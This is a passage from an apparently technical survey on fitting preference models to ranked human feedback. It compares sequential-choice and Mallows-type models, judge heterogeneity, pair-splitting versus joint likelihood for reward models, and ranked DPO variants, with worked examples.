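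Refitting the model with one option removed is the most direct test of independence. The best version randomly assigns judges to see either A, B and B′ or only A and B. In the example, the odds of A against B would be two to one with B′ present and even without it. With full rankings, the analyst can simulate the removal by deleting B′ from the existing data, which moves the estimated gap from −0.25 to 0. Single-best labels from one fixed set can't be used to simulate the removal, because discarding the labels that B′ won still leaves A with twice as many wins as B.

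### The Mallows-RMJ model

A failed test does not show which model to use instead, but one candidate is the Mallows-RMJ model, which Feng and Tang (2022) developed in *On A Mallows-type Model For (Ranked) Choices* for top-k rankings of candidate sets that can differ from person to person. Like other Mallows models, it assumes a central ranking, and the probability of any other ranking falls with its distance from the central one, at a rate controlled by a dispersion parameter φ between 0 and 1. Its distance measure, the Reverse Major Index (RMJ), gives the model closed-form probabilities.

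The first choice has a simple formula. If h options in the candidate set stand above option i in the central ranking, then

$$P(i \text{ first}) = \frac{\phi^{h}}{1 + \phi + \dots + \phi^{K-1}}$$

With the central ranking A, B, C, D and φ = 0.5, the numerators are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The winning probabilities are therefore 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15, the same as under the sequential choice model with weights 8, 4, 2 and 1.

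For a top-k ranking with options 1 to k in the reported order, the probability is

$$P(1 \succ \dots \succ k) = \frac{\psi(K-k)}{\psi(K)}\, \phi^{d}, \qquad \psi(n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \left(1 + \phi + \dots + \phi^{i-1}\right)$$

The distance d is the sum of two parts. The first part grows by K − i each time the judge's next pick is higher in the central ranking than the previous one, where i is the place of the previous pick. The second part is the number of options the judge left unranked that are above the judge's last pick in the central ranking.

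For "B, A" with four options, the judge moves up from B to A after the first pick, which adds 3 to the distance d. No unranked option stands above A, so d = 3. With a leading factor of 0.305, the probability is 0.305 × 0.5³ = 0.038. The distances for "B, C" and "B, D" are 1 and 2, which give probabilities of 0.152 and 0.076. If B comes first, A therefore comes second with probability 1/7, or 14%, compared with 8/11, or 73%, under the sequential choice model.

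Under the formula, each next pick depends on an ordering of the remaining options. The ordering starts just below the last pick in the central ranking, continues to the bottom, and then wraps round to the top. Each option is φ times as likely to be picked as the one before it. After B, the order is C, D, A, with probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. After C, it is D, A, B.

The ordinary Mallows model, which measures distance by the number of pairs in a different order from the central ranking, makes a third prediction. As *Choosing to Rank* (2018) explains, it too is a series of choices, with the same rule for first choices as above. It then applies this rule afresh to whatever remains, so A always heads the line until someone picks it. The three models give A these chances of coming second:

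| First choice | Sequential choice | Ordinary Mallows | Mallows-RMJ |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 73% | 57% | 14% |
| C | 62% | 57% | 29% |
| D | 57% | 57% | 57% |

All three models would fit single-best labels from these four answers equally well, no matter how many labels were collected. Second choices would quickly distinguish the sequential choice model from Mallows-RMJ. Among 100 judges, about 27 would pick B first. About 19 of those 27 would put A second under the sequential choice model, compared with only about 4 under Mallows-RMJ.

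Changing the candidate set also distinguishes Mallows-RMJ from the sequential choice model. In Mallows-RMJ, the better of two options wins with probability 1/(1 + φ), however far apart they are in the central ranking. With φ = 0.5 and a central ranking of A, B, C, D, the odds of choosing A over D are two to one when only those two are shown, and eight to one when all four are. The sequential choice model keeps the odds at eight to one in both cases.

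### Which model suits people better?

When a judge ranks B first and passes over A, the strongest option, the two models give opposite predictions for the second choice. Under the sequential choice model, the judge happened to overrate B, and A is still the most likely second choice. Under Mallows-RMJ, A becomes the least likely second choice. That could be right when A divides opinion. If A is a blunt answer that most people like and some dislike, those who reject it may well put it last.

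The Mallows-RMJ pattern is hard to believe as a general description of people. A judge who finds A and B almost equally good will often place B first and A second. Yet Mallows-RMJ gives the ranking B, A, C, D a probability of 0.025 and B, C, D, A a probability of 0.102, about four times as high. The ordinary Mallows model makes B, A, C, D the more likely of the two, because it reverses only one pair, while B, C, D, A reverses three. Mallows-RMJ also implies that an excellent answer beats a terrible one no more often than it beats a good one, which is implausible.

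Mallows-RMJ handles near-copies a little better than the sequential choice model does. When A competes with B alone and φ = 0.5, A wins 67% of the time, and adding a copy ranked just below B reduces this to 57%. In the sequential choice model with weights of 2 for A and 1 for each version of B, the copy reduces A's share from 67% to 50%. A's share in Mallows-RMJ never falls below 1 − φ, however many options are ranked below it. But Mallows-RMJ treats B and its copy differently, since the most likely second choice after B is the copy, while the most likely second choice after the copy is A.

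Tang and Feng argue that the model is robust to noisy feedback and to wrong assumptions about utilities because it uses only the order of the options. Feng and Tang also report that it generalises well on real choice data, especially when the data cover few different candidate sets. However, a model can predict well without describing how any one person ranks, and Tang and Feng's good results with it as a training loss came from rankings by a reward model. Second choices from actual judges would be more direct evidence. Until a developer has them, the sequential choice model is the more natural starting point for human rankings, with the tests above as a safeguard.

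### Judges with different tastes

A population can violate independence even if every judge in it obeys the sequential choice model. Suppose half the judges give A, B and B′ weights of 8, 1 and 1, and the other half give them weights of 1, 8 and 8. A and B each win half of their direct comparisons. But a judge who picks B first probably belongs to the second group, so B′ comes second in 75% of the rankings that put B first. One set of weights fitted to everyone's first choices would predict 40%.

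Pairwise data can hide such groups completely. If half the judges rank A, B, C and the other half rank C, B, A, every pair splits 50:50, just as it would if the judges ranked at random. Full rankings distinguish the two cases, because the divided judges use only two of the six possible orders and never put B first, while random judges use all six equally and put B first a third of the time. The difference matters in training because a developer might average out random noise but would want to serve two groups separately. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, many developers reduce the votes on each pair to the majority's choice, which removes even the evidence that judges disagreed.

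The contrast also holds when judges are not perfectly consistent. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) considers judges whose utilities are weighted sums of known features of an answer, such as relevance and style. If half the judges have coefficients β and the other half have −β, the two groups' probabilities of preferring an answer add up to one. Every pair then splits 50:50 whatever β is, so β cannot be recovered from any amount of pairwise data from unidentified judges.

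With a third option, two groups with opposite preferences no longer produce the same first-choice rates as equally good answers. Suppose the first group gives A, B and C weights of 4, 1 and 1/4, and the second group reverses those weights. A and C then each come first 40% of the time and B 19%, whereas three equally good answers would each come first a third of the time.

### When rankings identify the groups

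Chidambaram and colleagues apply a theorem from econometrics, by Fox and others, to show that such data determine the whole distribution of tastes in the population. One label from each judge is enough, and it need only name the best of three answers. The theorem has several conditions:

- Each judge follows the softmax, with a utility that is linear in known features of the answer.
- The number of judges grows without limit.
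- The features of the answers vary freely, over a range that includes zero for every feature.
- The answers that a judge sees do not depend on that judge's tastes.
- Extreme tastes are rare enough that the averages of all powers of the coefficients determine their distribution. Normal and uniform distributions satisfy this.

The paper's subtitle, *The Necessity of Ternary Preferences*, is therefore broader than its result. Pairs are insufficient when each judge gives only one label. If the developer can link many labels to the same judge, and the pairs are varied enough, pairwise data also identify that judge's coefficients. This requires at least as many different comparisons as features, which is manageable for five features but not for the thousands in a realistic reward model.

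Chidambaram and colleagues propose EM-DPO, a method for using the groups in training. It starts with one copy of the reference model for each supposed group and repeats two steps. It first calculates the probability that each judge belongs to each group, given the judge's labels and the current policies. It then trains each policy on all the labels, weighted by these probabilities. The theorem does not cover this procedure, because a language model's implicit reward is not linear in known features, and the repeated steps can settle on a poor solution.

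They tested it on simulated judges with three personalities who chose between short self-descriptions. Two of the personalities were exact opposites, each with 30% of the judges, and every judge gave one label. Accuracy is the share of test choices that the best of the trained policies predicted for each group:

| Method | First opposite | Second opposite | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, one policy | 53% | 51% | 67% |
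| EM-DPO, best of two | 52% | 55% | 65% |
| EM-DPO, best of three | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Separate DPO with known groups | 76% | 77% | 71% |

The third option improved predictions for the two opposed groups, as the theory suggests, but slightly worsened them for the third group. Most of the gap between these results and those with known groups remained, although the known-group results also used more data. A best-of-three label implies two comparisons and a pair gives only one, so some of the improvement may come from the extra information rather than from better identification of the groups.

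The requirements are stricter if every option has its own free utility in each group. Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, study a population of R groups that each follow the sequential choice model and rank a fixed list of options. They prove that top-k rankings alone cannot always identify the groups if k is at most 2R − 2. With two groups, top-3 rankings are enough but top-2 rankings are not. With three groups, k must be at least 5. A developer can also identify two groups by combining top-2 rankings with pairwise comparisons, or by collecting single-best labels on sets of two, three and four options.

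The results of the two papers are compatible. With features, every candidate set provides information about the same few coefficients, while the options in a fixed list have no such link. Zhao and Xia also use a strict definition, under which a format fails if just one pair of different populations would produce the same data, even if most populations could still be distinguished.

The same distinction explains an apparent counterexample, a toy experiment in which *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) recovers two annotators' separate preferences from pairs without knowing who gave which label. The experiment assumes the correct number of annotators and the correct model of how they choose. Pairs may suffice under such assumptions, but they cannot reveal the preferences of every population. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025)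 proves that, without information about the annotators, no method that minimises an average loss over pairwise labels can reliably learn how much reward gaps vary between annotators.

If the interface allows only pairs, a developer can ask some judges the same question twice to separate lasting differences between judges from noise. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that these differences equal the rate at which two different judges disagree, minus the rate at which one judge disagrees with their own earlier answer, multiplied by two. The result lies between 0 and 1. On a pair that splits 50:50, different judges disagree half the time, so the measure is 1 if judges never contradict themselves (the population is divided), 0.4 if they do so 30% of the time, and 0 if they do so half the time (their choices are noise). The method has been tested only on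 synthetic data in that paper. It assumes that a judge's two answers are independent apart from the judge's lasting tastes, so judges who remember their first answer would make the population look more divided than it is.

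## Fitting a reward model to rankings

A developer can train a reward model on the joint likelihood of each ranking, or split the rankings into pairs and train on those. Both methods can recover the true utilities if judges follow the sequential choice model, but pair-splitting does so only with the right pairs.

### Two losses for one ranking

Both methods start with the network scoring all K answers to a prompt. The code puts the scores in the judge's order, with the unranked answers last. The joint method then applies the formula derived earlier, with one term per reported rank. Pair-splitting compares each ranked answer with every answer below it and adds up the ordinary pairwise losses:

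$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{split}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{k} \sum_{l=j+1}^{K} \log \sigma(u_j - u_l)$$

For the ranking "A, B" of four answers with weights 8, 4, 2 and 1, the two losses push the utilities in the same directions:

| Answer | Joint ranking likelihood | Pair-splitting |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.467 | +0.644 |
| B | +0.162 | +0.200 |
| C | −0.419 | −0.533 |
| D | −0.210 | −0.311 |

A full ranking of nine answers has 8 informative terms in the joint loss and 36 in the split loss. With a large neural network, how the developer stores the pairs affects computing time much more than the number of terms does, because scoring the answers takes far longer than adding up the terms. If the 36 pairs are separate training examples, the network has to process 72 answers instead of nine. Keeping the nine answers together avoids the repetition but needs enough memory for all of them at once.

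### Which pairs to keep

An estimator is consistent if it approaches the true utilities as the data grow. Pair-splitting, which pairs each pick with every item left at that stage, is consistent under the sequential choice model. Whenever B and D are both available, the odds that the judge picks B rather than D equal the ratio of their weights, regardless of the other items. The resulting comparisons therefore have the correct odds.

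Choosing pairs by their final places breaks this argument, because the loser's place depends on later picks. Suppose judges fully rank B, C and D, with weights of 4, 2 and 1. The true odds of B against D are four to one. The table shows how often each outcome would appear in the training data, per ranking, under several rules:

| Pairs kept | B over D | D over B | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.800 | 0.200 | 4.00 |
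| First against last only | 0.381 | 0.048 | 8.00 |
| Neighbouring places only | 0.419 | 0.152 | 2.75 |
| All pairs, with first against last counted twice | 1.181 | 0.248 | 4.77 |

The first-against-last rule counts a win for B over D only if C also beats D, and a win for D over B only if C also beats B. C is much more likely to beat D than to beat B, so the rule discards a larger share of D's wins. Using only neighbouring pairs creates the opposite bias because it leaves out the rankings in which B and D are furthest apart.

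In this example, a model trained on first-against-last pairs would learn weights in the ratio 8 : 2.4 : 1. The order is right, but the utility gap between B and D is 2.08 instead of 1.39, and more data would not correct it. Keeping only the best and worst answers is a common practice, which Tang and Feng criticise. A developer who wants just one pair per ranking can draw it at random, which keeps the odds correct.

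Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, give the general rule, which they credit to Azari Soufiani and others. An option can be the winner in training pairs only if the record places every other option above or below it, with at least one below. The developer must then pair it with all the options below it and weight those pairs equally. Any other pair makes the estimates inconsistent for some utilities.

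In a top-k ranking, every ranked option meets this condition, so all the implied pairs are valid. Other records may imply many invalid pairs. Khetan and Oh give an example with six items, where a beats b and d, b beats c, c and d both beat e, and e beats f. The record implies 13 pairs, but only a, e and f have a definite position relative to all the others, and f has nothing below it. The six valid pairs are therefore e over f and the five that a wins.

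The rule also excludes unordered ticks. If judges tick the best two of B, C and D, no valid pairs remain, because the order of the two ticked answers is unknown. Training on each ticked answer beating the unticked one would make the odds of B against D 5.8 to one instead of four to one.

Khetan and Oh assume that the form of the rankings is fixed in advance, for instance that every judge ranks exactly two answers. Their proof does not cover judges who rank more answers when they see clear differences.

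Splitting was originally meant to save computing time by avoiding the long sums over possible orders that some records with unordered groups require. An ordered top-k ranking requires no such sum, so this reason does not apply to it.

### How much precision splitting loses

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares the two losses for full rankings and proves that both estimators converge on the true reward, but the joint one has smaller variance in large samples. This is because the joint loss is the true likelihood of the data, and no well-behaved estimator has lower variance than maximum likelihood in the limit.

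The result assumes that judges follow the sequential choice model exactly, that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and answer, that the features and coefficients are bounded, and that K is small. In a language model, the features would be the inputs to the final layer, and only that layer would be trained. Training a real reward model usually updates the rest of the network too.

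Theory alone does not show whether the difference is worth caring about, but for equally good answers it is easy to calculate. When m options remain, pair-splitting multiplies the joint method's push by m/2. With nine answers, the first pick therefore gets 4.5 times the weight of the last, although it carries less than twice as much information. The next table gives the precision of pair-splitting relative to the joint method, measured by the inverse of the variance:

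| Answers, fully ranked | All pairs weighted equally | Each stage's pairs divided by their number |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96% | 98% |
| 4 | 94% | 97% |
| 5 | 92% | 97% |
| 9 | 88% | 97% |

With four answers, 100 rankings analysed jointly are about as informative as 106 rankings split into pairs. Splitting loses more information with nine answers, but the developer can recover most of it by dividing each pair's weight by the number of pairs at its stage. The estimates stay consistent because all the pairs at one stage still count equally. Khetan and Oh also study how to weight the stages, and derive the weights with the best error bound among consistent pair-splitting methods.

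Simulations by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao agree with this pattern. The simulations used random features and rewards in three dimensions, with between 10 and 500 rankings of four or nine answers. The joint method had the smaller error, and the difference was larger with nine answers.

Their finite-sample bound for the joint method, however, grows with K, while their bound for pair-splitting does not. The researchers attribute this to a loose proof for the joint method, so it isn't evidence that splitting needs less data.

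The extra weight on early picks could even help with human judges. If their lower ranks are noisier, as the survey evidence suggests, the best analysis would give those ranks less weight. The joint method also loses its theoretical advantage when the sequential choice model is wrong, as in the earlier example with several informative answers and one concise answer.

An accurate reward estimate doesn't guarantee a good policy under either loss. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao construct a problem with four possible answers in which always choosing the answer with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons the developer collects. One answer rarely appears in the data, so its estimated reward is very uncertain, and the policy picks it whenever the estimate happens to be too high. They analyse a remedy called pessimism, which subtracts an allowance for uncertainty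 from the estimated reward before choosing an answer. They see the penalty for moving away from the reference model as a practical substitute.

### Why the error bars come out too small

Pairs from one ranking are not independent because they share answers. Suppose a judge ranks three equally good answers, A, B and C. If the judge happens to overrate A, then A is likely to beat both B and C. A beats both with probability 1/3, compared with 1/4 if the comparisons were independent, so the two results have a correlation of 1/3.

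With K answers, A takes part in K − 1 such comparisons. Their correlation makes the variance of A's number of wins larger than independence would imply, by a factor of

$$1 + \frac{K-2}{3} = \frac{K+1}{3}$$

The factor is 1.67 for four answers and 3.33 for nine. Software that treats the pairs as independent omits this factor, so its 95% confidence intervals contain the true utility gap only about 87% of the time with four answers and 72% with nine.

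The problem remains when the utilities differ. The table shows standard errors for 1,000 full rankings of B, C and D, again with weights of 4, 2 and 1:

| Utility gap | Joint method | Pair-splitting, correct | Pair-splitting, pairs treated as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| B–C | 0.061 | 0.061 | 0.056 |
| C–D | 0.064 | 0.066 | 0.056 |
| B–D | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.061 |

A developer who compared the reported errors of the two methods would conclude that pair-splitting is more precise, although the opposite is true.

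The estimates themselves need no correction, only the errors. The variance formula that Zhu, Jordan and Jiao give for the split estimator is an example of what statisticians call a sandwich estimator:

$$V = H^{-1} J H^{-1}, \qquad J = \mathbb{E}\big[g\,g^{\top}\big]$$

H is the average curvature of the split loss, and g is the sum of the loss gradients from all the pairs in one ranking. J includes the correlations between pairs in a ranking only if their gradients are summed before squaring. Dividing V by the number of rankings gives the variance of the estimate. Alternatively, the developer can use the bootstrap, which refits the model on many random resamples of the data. Each resample must draw whole rankings, not individual pairs.

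Comparisons that share no answer, such as A–B and C–D, are independent under the sequential choice model. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) uses this property to obtain several comparisons of the same two options from one query. The judge ranks a list containing several copies of each option, and each copy of one is paired with a copy of the other. The paper warns that this may reduce the number of queries only in the model, because a person is unlikely to rank the copies independently.

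The same warning applies to ordinary rankings. A judge who likes short answers may prefer A to B and C to D because A and C are shorter. If the judge ranks answers to 50 prompts, that preference carries over to all of them. Neither the joint likelihood nor a sandwich formula applied to each ranking separately accounts for this dependence between a judge's rankings. The developer would have to sum the gradients for each judge before squaring them, or resample judges instead of rankings.

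### Experiments in which splitting did better

Lee and colleagues also compared the losses, using simulated judges who followed the sequential choice model exactly. The table shows the average reward lost after 200 rounds, over 20 runs. Their algorithm for choosing informative sets, M-AUPO, showed five answers per round, as did the random method, while Best&Ref always showed two.

| Method | Joint ranking likelihood | Pair-splitting |
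|---|---|---|
| Best&Ref | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Random sets | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| M-AUPO | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Best&Ref uses only two answers, so the losses are identical and the difference of 0.01 must be due to chance or rounding. The difference for random sets is no larger. Only the M-AUPO results suggest a real advantage for pair-splitting, but there the loss affects both the estimates and the choice of sets, because each version of the algorithm chooses its own.

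To choose a set under the joint loss, M-AUPO must average over the rankings that the judge might give. The researchers approximated this average with five random rankings, but computed the split version's score exactly. They blame the approximation for the joint version's weaker result. The joint version was also slower, taking 2.71 seconds for 200 rounds with sets of five, compared with 1.10 for the split version. With sets of ten, the times were 6.89 and 1.31 seconds.

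Both versions also learned online, adjusting the estimates after each ranking without returning to old data. The joint version makes one adjustment per stage and the split version makes one per pair. For a ranking of five answers, the split version therefore makes ten adjustments, while the joint version makes four that carry information. The large-sample theorem applies to a loss minimised over the whole dataset, so it does not determine which of these online methods should perform better after 200 rounds.

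The results are therefore compatible. For five equally good answers, the joint method's theoretical advantage is about 8% in variance, or 4% in the typical error, and a rough approximation elsewhere in the algorithm can easily increase the error by more than that. The split version also has a better guarantee at small sample sizes, because its secondary term lacks the factor of K⁴. In the earlier example with five features, B = 1 and K = 5, its main term exceeds the secondary term after about 20 million rounds instead of eight trillion, though the experiments ran for far fewer than 20 million.

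Lee and colleagues used only pair-splitting on real prompts and answers. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* provides a comparison with rankings from an actual AI judge. Its researchers trained simulated robot arms on three tasks, with the same ranking procedure and number of queries for both losses. The table gives the success rates, with the joint likelihood first and pair-splitting second:

| Task | K = 3 | K = 4 | K = 5 |
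|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 74% / 83% | 86% / 84% | 81% / 89% |
| Close a door | 40% / 44% | 48% / 52% | 54% / 47% |
| Press a button | 22% / 36% | 41% / 45% | 26% / 7% |

Pair-splitting did better in six of the nine comparisons, but the largest difference, for pressing a button with K = 5, favoured the joint likelihood. Its p-value was 0.045 before correction for multiple comparisons and 0.405 after. No other difference was significant even before correction. Each figure is an average over only five training runs, and many standard errors exceed ten percentage points, so the experiment could not have detected an efficiency difference of a few per cent.

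For small candidate sets, the choice of loss therefore matters less than using valid pairs. The joint likelihood is the natural choice if the sequential choice model fits, since it takes no more computation and its standard errors need no correction for pairs that share answers. Pair-splitting is reasonable if the developer already has software for pairs or doubts that the sequential choice model fits.

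### InstructGPT and current practice

InstructGPT (2022) is the best-known example of splitting rankings into pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all their rankings into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. When nine answers are ranked, each appears in eight pairs, so one pass can update the model on the same answer eight times.

To solve this, they kept all the pairs from one prompt together in a single batch element, a group of examples that the network processes in the same training step. The network scored each answer once and used that score in every pair that included it. This prevented the overfitting, improved accuracy on held-out comparisons and avoided most of the repeated computation. The pairs were still correlated, but they contributed to one update instead of many.

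The InstructGPT loss also divides the sum for each prompt by the number of pairs, so a ranking of nine answers counts as much as a ranking of four. When the answers are equally good, this gives longer rankings too little weight. Counting every pair equally would give the nine-answer ranking six times the weight of the four-answer one, but the most precise weighting gives it only three times the weight, because each of its pairs shares answers with more of the other pairs. Dividing each ranking's sum by K + 1, where K is the number of answers, produces this weighting. The correction doesn't matter if every prompt has the same number of answers.

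Little is public about how commercial developers fitted reward models to rankings in 2025 and 2026. In a February 2026 version of their paper, Lee and colleagues describe pair-splitting as the method in current language model training, but their example is InstructGPT. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* reports that systems that learn from vision-language models have mostly used pairwise labels. These remarks suggest that pairs are still the default in research, but are weak evidence about commercial systems.

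### Answers that always win

Splitting a ranking into pairs doesn't solve the problem of an option that wins every comparison, because the pairs contain the same wins and losses. Keeping only some of the pairs can create this problem by discarding the few that an option lost.

The pseudo-comparisons that Turner and colleagues add against an imaginary option keep the estimates finite under either loss. If A beats B in all ten of their comparisons, and each also gets one fictitious win and one fictitious loss against the imaginary option, the estimated gap between A and B is 2.76, which corresponds to a 94% probability that A beats B. If A wins 100 out of 100, the same pseudo-comparisons give a gap of 4.78 and a probability of 99.2%.

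When both options have won some comparisons, the pseudo-comparisons make little difference. If A wins 67 out of 100 comparisons, they reduce the gap in estimated utility only from 0.71 to 0.70. Turner and colleagues compare them to a Bayesian prior that pulls estimates towards equal utilities until the data outweigh it.

A developer can apply the same idea to a neural reward model by giving the imaginary answer a fixed reward of zero. One fictitious win and one fictitious loss for an answer with reward r add this to the loss:

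$$-\log \sigma(r) - \log \sigma(-r) = \log\left(2 + e^{r} + e^{-r}\right)$$

The term is smallest at r = 0 and grows roughly in proportion to the size of r when r is far from 0, so it stops rewards from growing without limit. It also fixes each prompt's free constant by pulling that prompt's rewards towards zero. This makes the rewards easier to handle numerically but not comparable across prompts, because the imaginary answer carries no information about which prompts received better answers. The developer should give the term a small weight, since each answer usually appears in only one ranking and a full imaginary win and loss would weigh heavily relative to so little real data.

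## Training a policy directly on rankings

A developer can use DPO to train the policy directly on top-k rankings, without fitting a reward model first. Newer losses keep DPO's implicit reward but replace the sequential choice model or change how they treat ties and doubtful rankings.

### From the choice formula to ranked DPO

In DPO, the reward of an answer equals its implicit reward $\hat r$ plus the unknown term β log Z(x). Putting this reward into stage j of the sequential choice formula gives

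$$\frac{e^{\hat r_j + \beta \log Z(x)}}{\sum_{l=j}^{K} e^{\hat r_l + \beta \log Z(x)}} = \frac{Z(x)^{\beta}\, e^{\hat r_j}}{Z(x)^{\beta} \sum_{l=j}^{K} e^{\hat r_l}} = \frac{e^{\hat r_j}}{\sum_{l=j}^{K} e^{\hat r_l}}$$

Z(x) depends on the prompt but not on the answer, so the same factor multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator. It therefore cancels at every stage, however many answers remain. The negative logarithm of the product is the ranked DPO loss:

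$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \left[ \log \sum_{l=j}^{K} e^{\hat r_l} - \hat r_j \right], \qquad \hat r_i = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

With two answers and one rank, the loss is the ordinary DPO loss. Unranked answers appear in every denominator and never in a numerator, so training always lowers their implicit rewards relative to the ranked ones. Tang and Feng call the loss MNL-PO-Top-k, after the multinomial logit, and other papers call it PL-DPO. PRO (preference ranking optimization, 2024) was an early method that applied the sequential choice formula to ordered lists of answers. K-order ranking preference optimization (2025) also focuses on the top ranks.

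### A worked example

Suppose a judge ranks answer A first and B second, and leaves C and D unranked. Partway through training with β = 0.1, the log-ratios of the policy's probabilities to the reference model's are +2 for A, −1 for B, +3 for C and −3 for D, so the implicit rewards are 0.2, −0.1, 0.3 and −0.3. As before, the push on an answer at each stage is 1 minus its predicted probability if the judge picked it, and the negative of its predicted probability otherwise.

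| Answer | Log-ratio | Implicit reward | Weight | Push at stage 1 | Push at stage 2 | Total push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | 0.2 | 1.221 | +0.710 | – | +0.710 |
| B | −1 | −0.1 | 0.905 | −0.215 | +0.698 | +0.483 |
| C | +3 | 0.3 | 1.350 | −0.320 | −0.451 | −0.771 |
| D | −3 | −0.3 | 0.741 | −0.176 | −0.247 | −0.423 |

The weights add up to 4.217, or 2.996 without A. The loss is therefore log(4.217/1.221) + log(2.996/0.905) = 1.239 + 1.197 = 2.436. It was log 4 + log 3 = 2.485 at the start of training, so the policy has learned very little of this ranking. The loss pushes C's probability down the most because the policy has raised it the most.

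A training step changes the network's parameters θ, and through them the probabilities of the answers. The gradient combines the pushes:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta \sum_{i=1}^{K} \text{push}_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_i \mid x)$$

At the start of training, when all implicit rewards are zero, the pushes are +0.75 for A, +0.417 for B and −0.583 for each of C and D. A single-best label would push B, C and D down by 0.25 each. With a full ranking, the third of four answers receives −1/4 − 1/3 + 1/2 = −0.083, so ranked DPO pushes it down slightly even if it is a good answer ranked below two better ones.

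### The Mallows-RMJ loss

Tang and Feng also derive a loss from the Mallows-RMJ model, in which the probability of a top-k ranking falls by a factor of φ for each unit of distance from a central ranking. They use the ranking by implicit reward as the central ranking. The negative log-likelihood is then −log φ times the distance, plus a term that does not depend on the policy.

The distance counts misordered pairs, so it jumps when two rewards cross and is flat everywhere else. A flat function has no gradient to follow. Tang and Feng therefore replace each jump with the sigmoid σ, which gives

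$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \phi(x) \left[ \sum_{i=1}^{k-1} (K - i)\, \sigma(\hat r_{i+1} - \hat r_i) + \sum_{j=k+1}^{K} \sigma(\hat r_j - \hat r_k) \right]$$

The first sum compares neighbouring ranks and gives more weight to the top of the list. The second compares the unranked answers only with the last ranked answer. In the worked example, the exact distance is 1, because C has a higher implicit reward than B. The smoothed distance is 3σ(−0.3) + σ(0.4) + σ(−0.2) = 2.33. Smoothing also makes the loss depend on the size of the reward gaps, although the original model uses only the order of the rewards.

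The dispersion φ(x) varies by prompt, and estimating it properly would take many rankings of the same answers. Tang and Feng instead adapt a proxy that Chen and colleagues had proposed for pairs. It is based on entropy, a measure of how uncertain the language model is about the next token (a word or part of a word):

$$-\log \phi(x) \approx -\log \frac{\text{average next-token entropy}}{\log(\text{vocabulary size})}$$

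With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, an average entropy of 0.6 gives a prompt a weight of 2.98, and an entropy of 2 gives it 1.77, so training gives more weight to prompts on which the model is confident. The proxy can fail when the model is confident in its wording but judges disagree about which answer is better.

In the worked example, leaving out the common factor −log φ, the pushes are +0.733 for A, −0.246 for B, −0.240 for C and −0.248 for D. B goes down even though the judge ranked it second, because its comparison with A has a weight of 3 and its comparisons with C and D have a weight of 1 each. At the very start of training, for any k, the pushes equal those of a single-best label, which are +0.75 for A and −0.25 for each of the others.

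The second rank takes effect as A's reward pulls ahead of B's and the comparison between them weakens. If the loss could move the four rewards freely, B's reward would keep falling until A's was about 1.3 higher, and then start to rise. With β = 0.1, the ratio of A's probability to B's would by then have grown by a factor of several hundred thousand.

### Comparing higher- and lower-ranked answers

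The family of losses called f-RPO, which *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* introduces, does not model how a judge builds a ranking. It defines one distribution that favours higher-ranked answers and another that favours lower-ranked ones, and trains the implicit reward to tell them apart. To draw from the first, pick a rank i with probability proportional to K − i and take its answer. To draw from the second, pick i in the same way, then take an answer from a lower rank j with probability proportional to j − i. For four ranked answers, the chances of drawing each one are:

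| Rank | Drawn as a higher-ranked answer, a | Drawn as a lower-ranked answer, b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.64 |

The loss depends on how the developer measures the difference between the two distributions. The paper gives six versions. One of them, based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, amounts to an ordinary classifier that predicts which distribution an answer came from. The two versions that the paper favours use the reverse Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence and the total variation distance:

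$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reverse KL}} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \left( a_i\, e^{-\hat r_i} + b_i\, \hat r_i \right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{total variation}} = -\frac12 \sum_{i=1}^{K} (a_i - b_i)\, \sigma(\hat r_i)$$

In both, the second-ranked answer rises at the start and the third falls slightly, much as in ranked DPO. The reverse KL version pushes the last answer down with a constant force of 0.64, however unlikely that answer already is, so the loss on a single ranking has no lower limit. With total variation, the push weakens as an implicit reward moves away from zero in either direction.

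The paper defines f-RPO only for full rankings. A developer with top-2 rankings of four answers could average the loss over both orders of the unranked pair, C and D. Each would then get the mean of the third and fourth rows, which is 0.08 for a and 0.46 for b.

Unlike the losses above, f-RPO uses each implicit reward on its own rather than in differences, so Z(x) does not cancel. The loss sets a target for each reward. Under reverse KL, an answer's target probability is its reference probability times R^(1/β), where R is the answer's density in the first distribution divided by its density in the second. The proof assumes that the policy can reach all these targets at once. But a policy's probabilities must add up to one, and the targets may not, so a real policy may only approximate them.

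### Guarding against wrong rankings

A ranking can be wrong because the annotator was careless, two answers were nearly tied, or a reward model misjudged one. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, train against the possibility that part of the label is wrong. They imagine an adversary who can move a share ρ of the probability from the observed ranking to any other ranking of the same answers. The adversary's best choice is to put the whole share on the ranking with the highest loss, so the robust loss is

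$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = (1 - \rho)\, \mathcal{L}(\text{observed ranking}) + \rho \max_{\text{rankings}} \mathcal{L}$$

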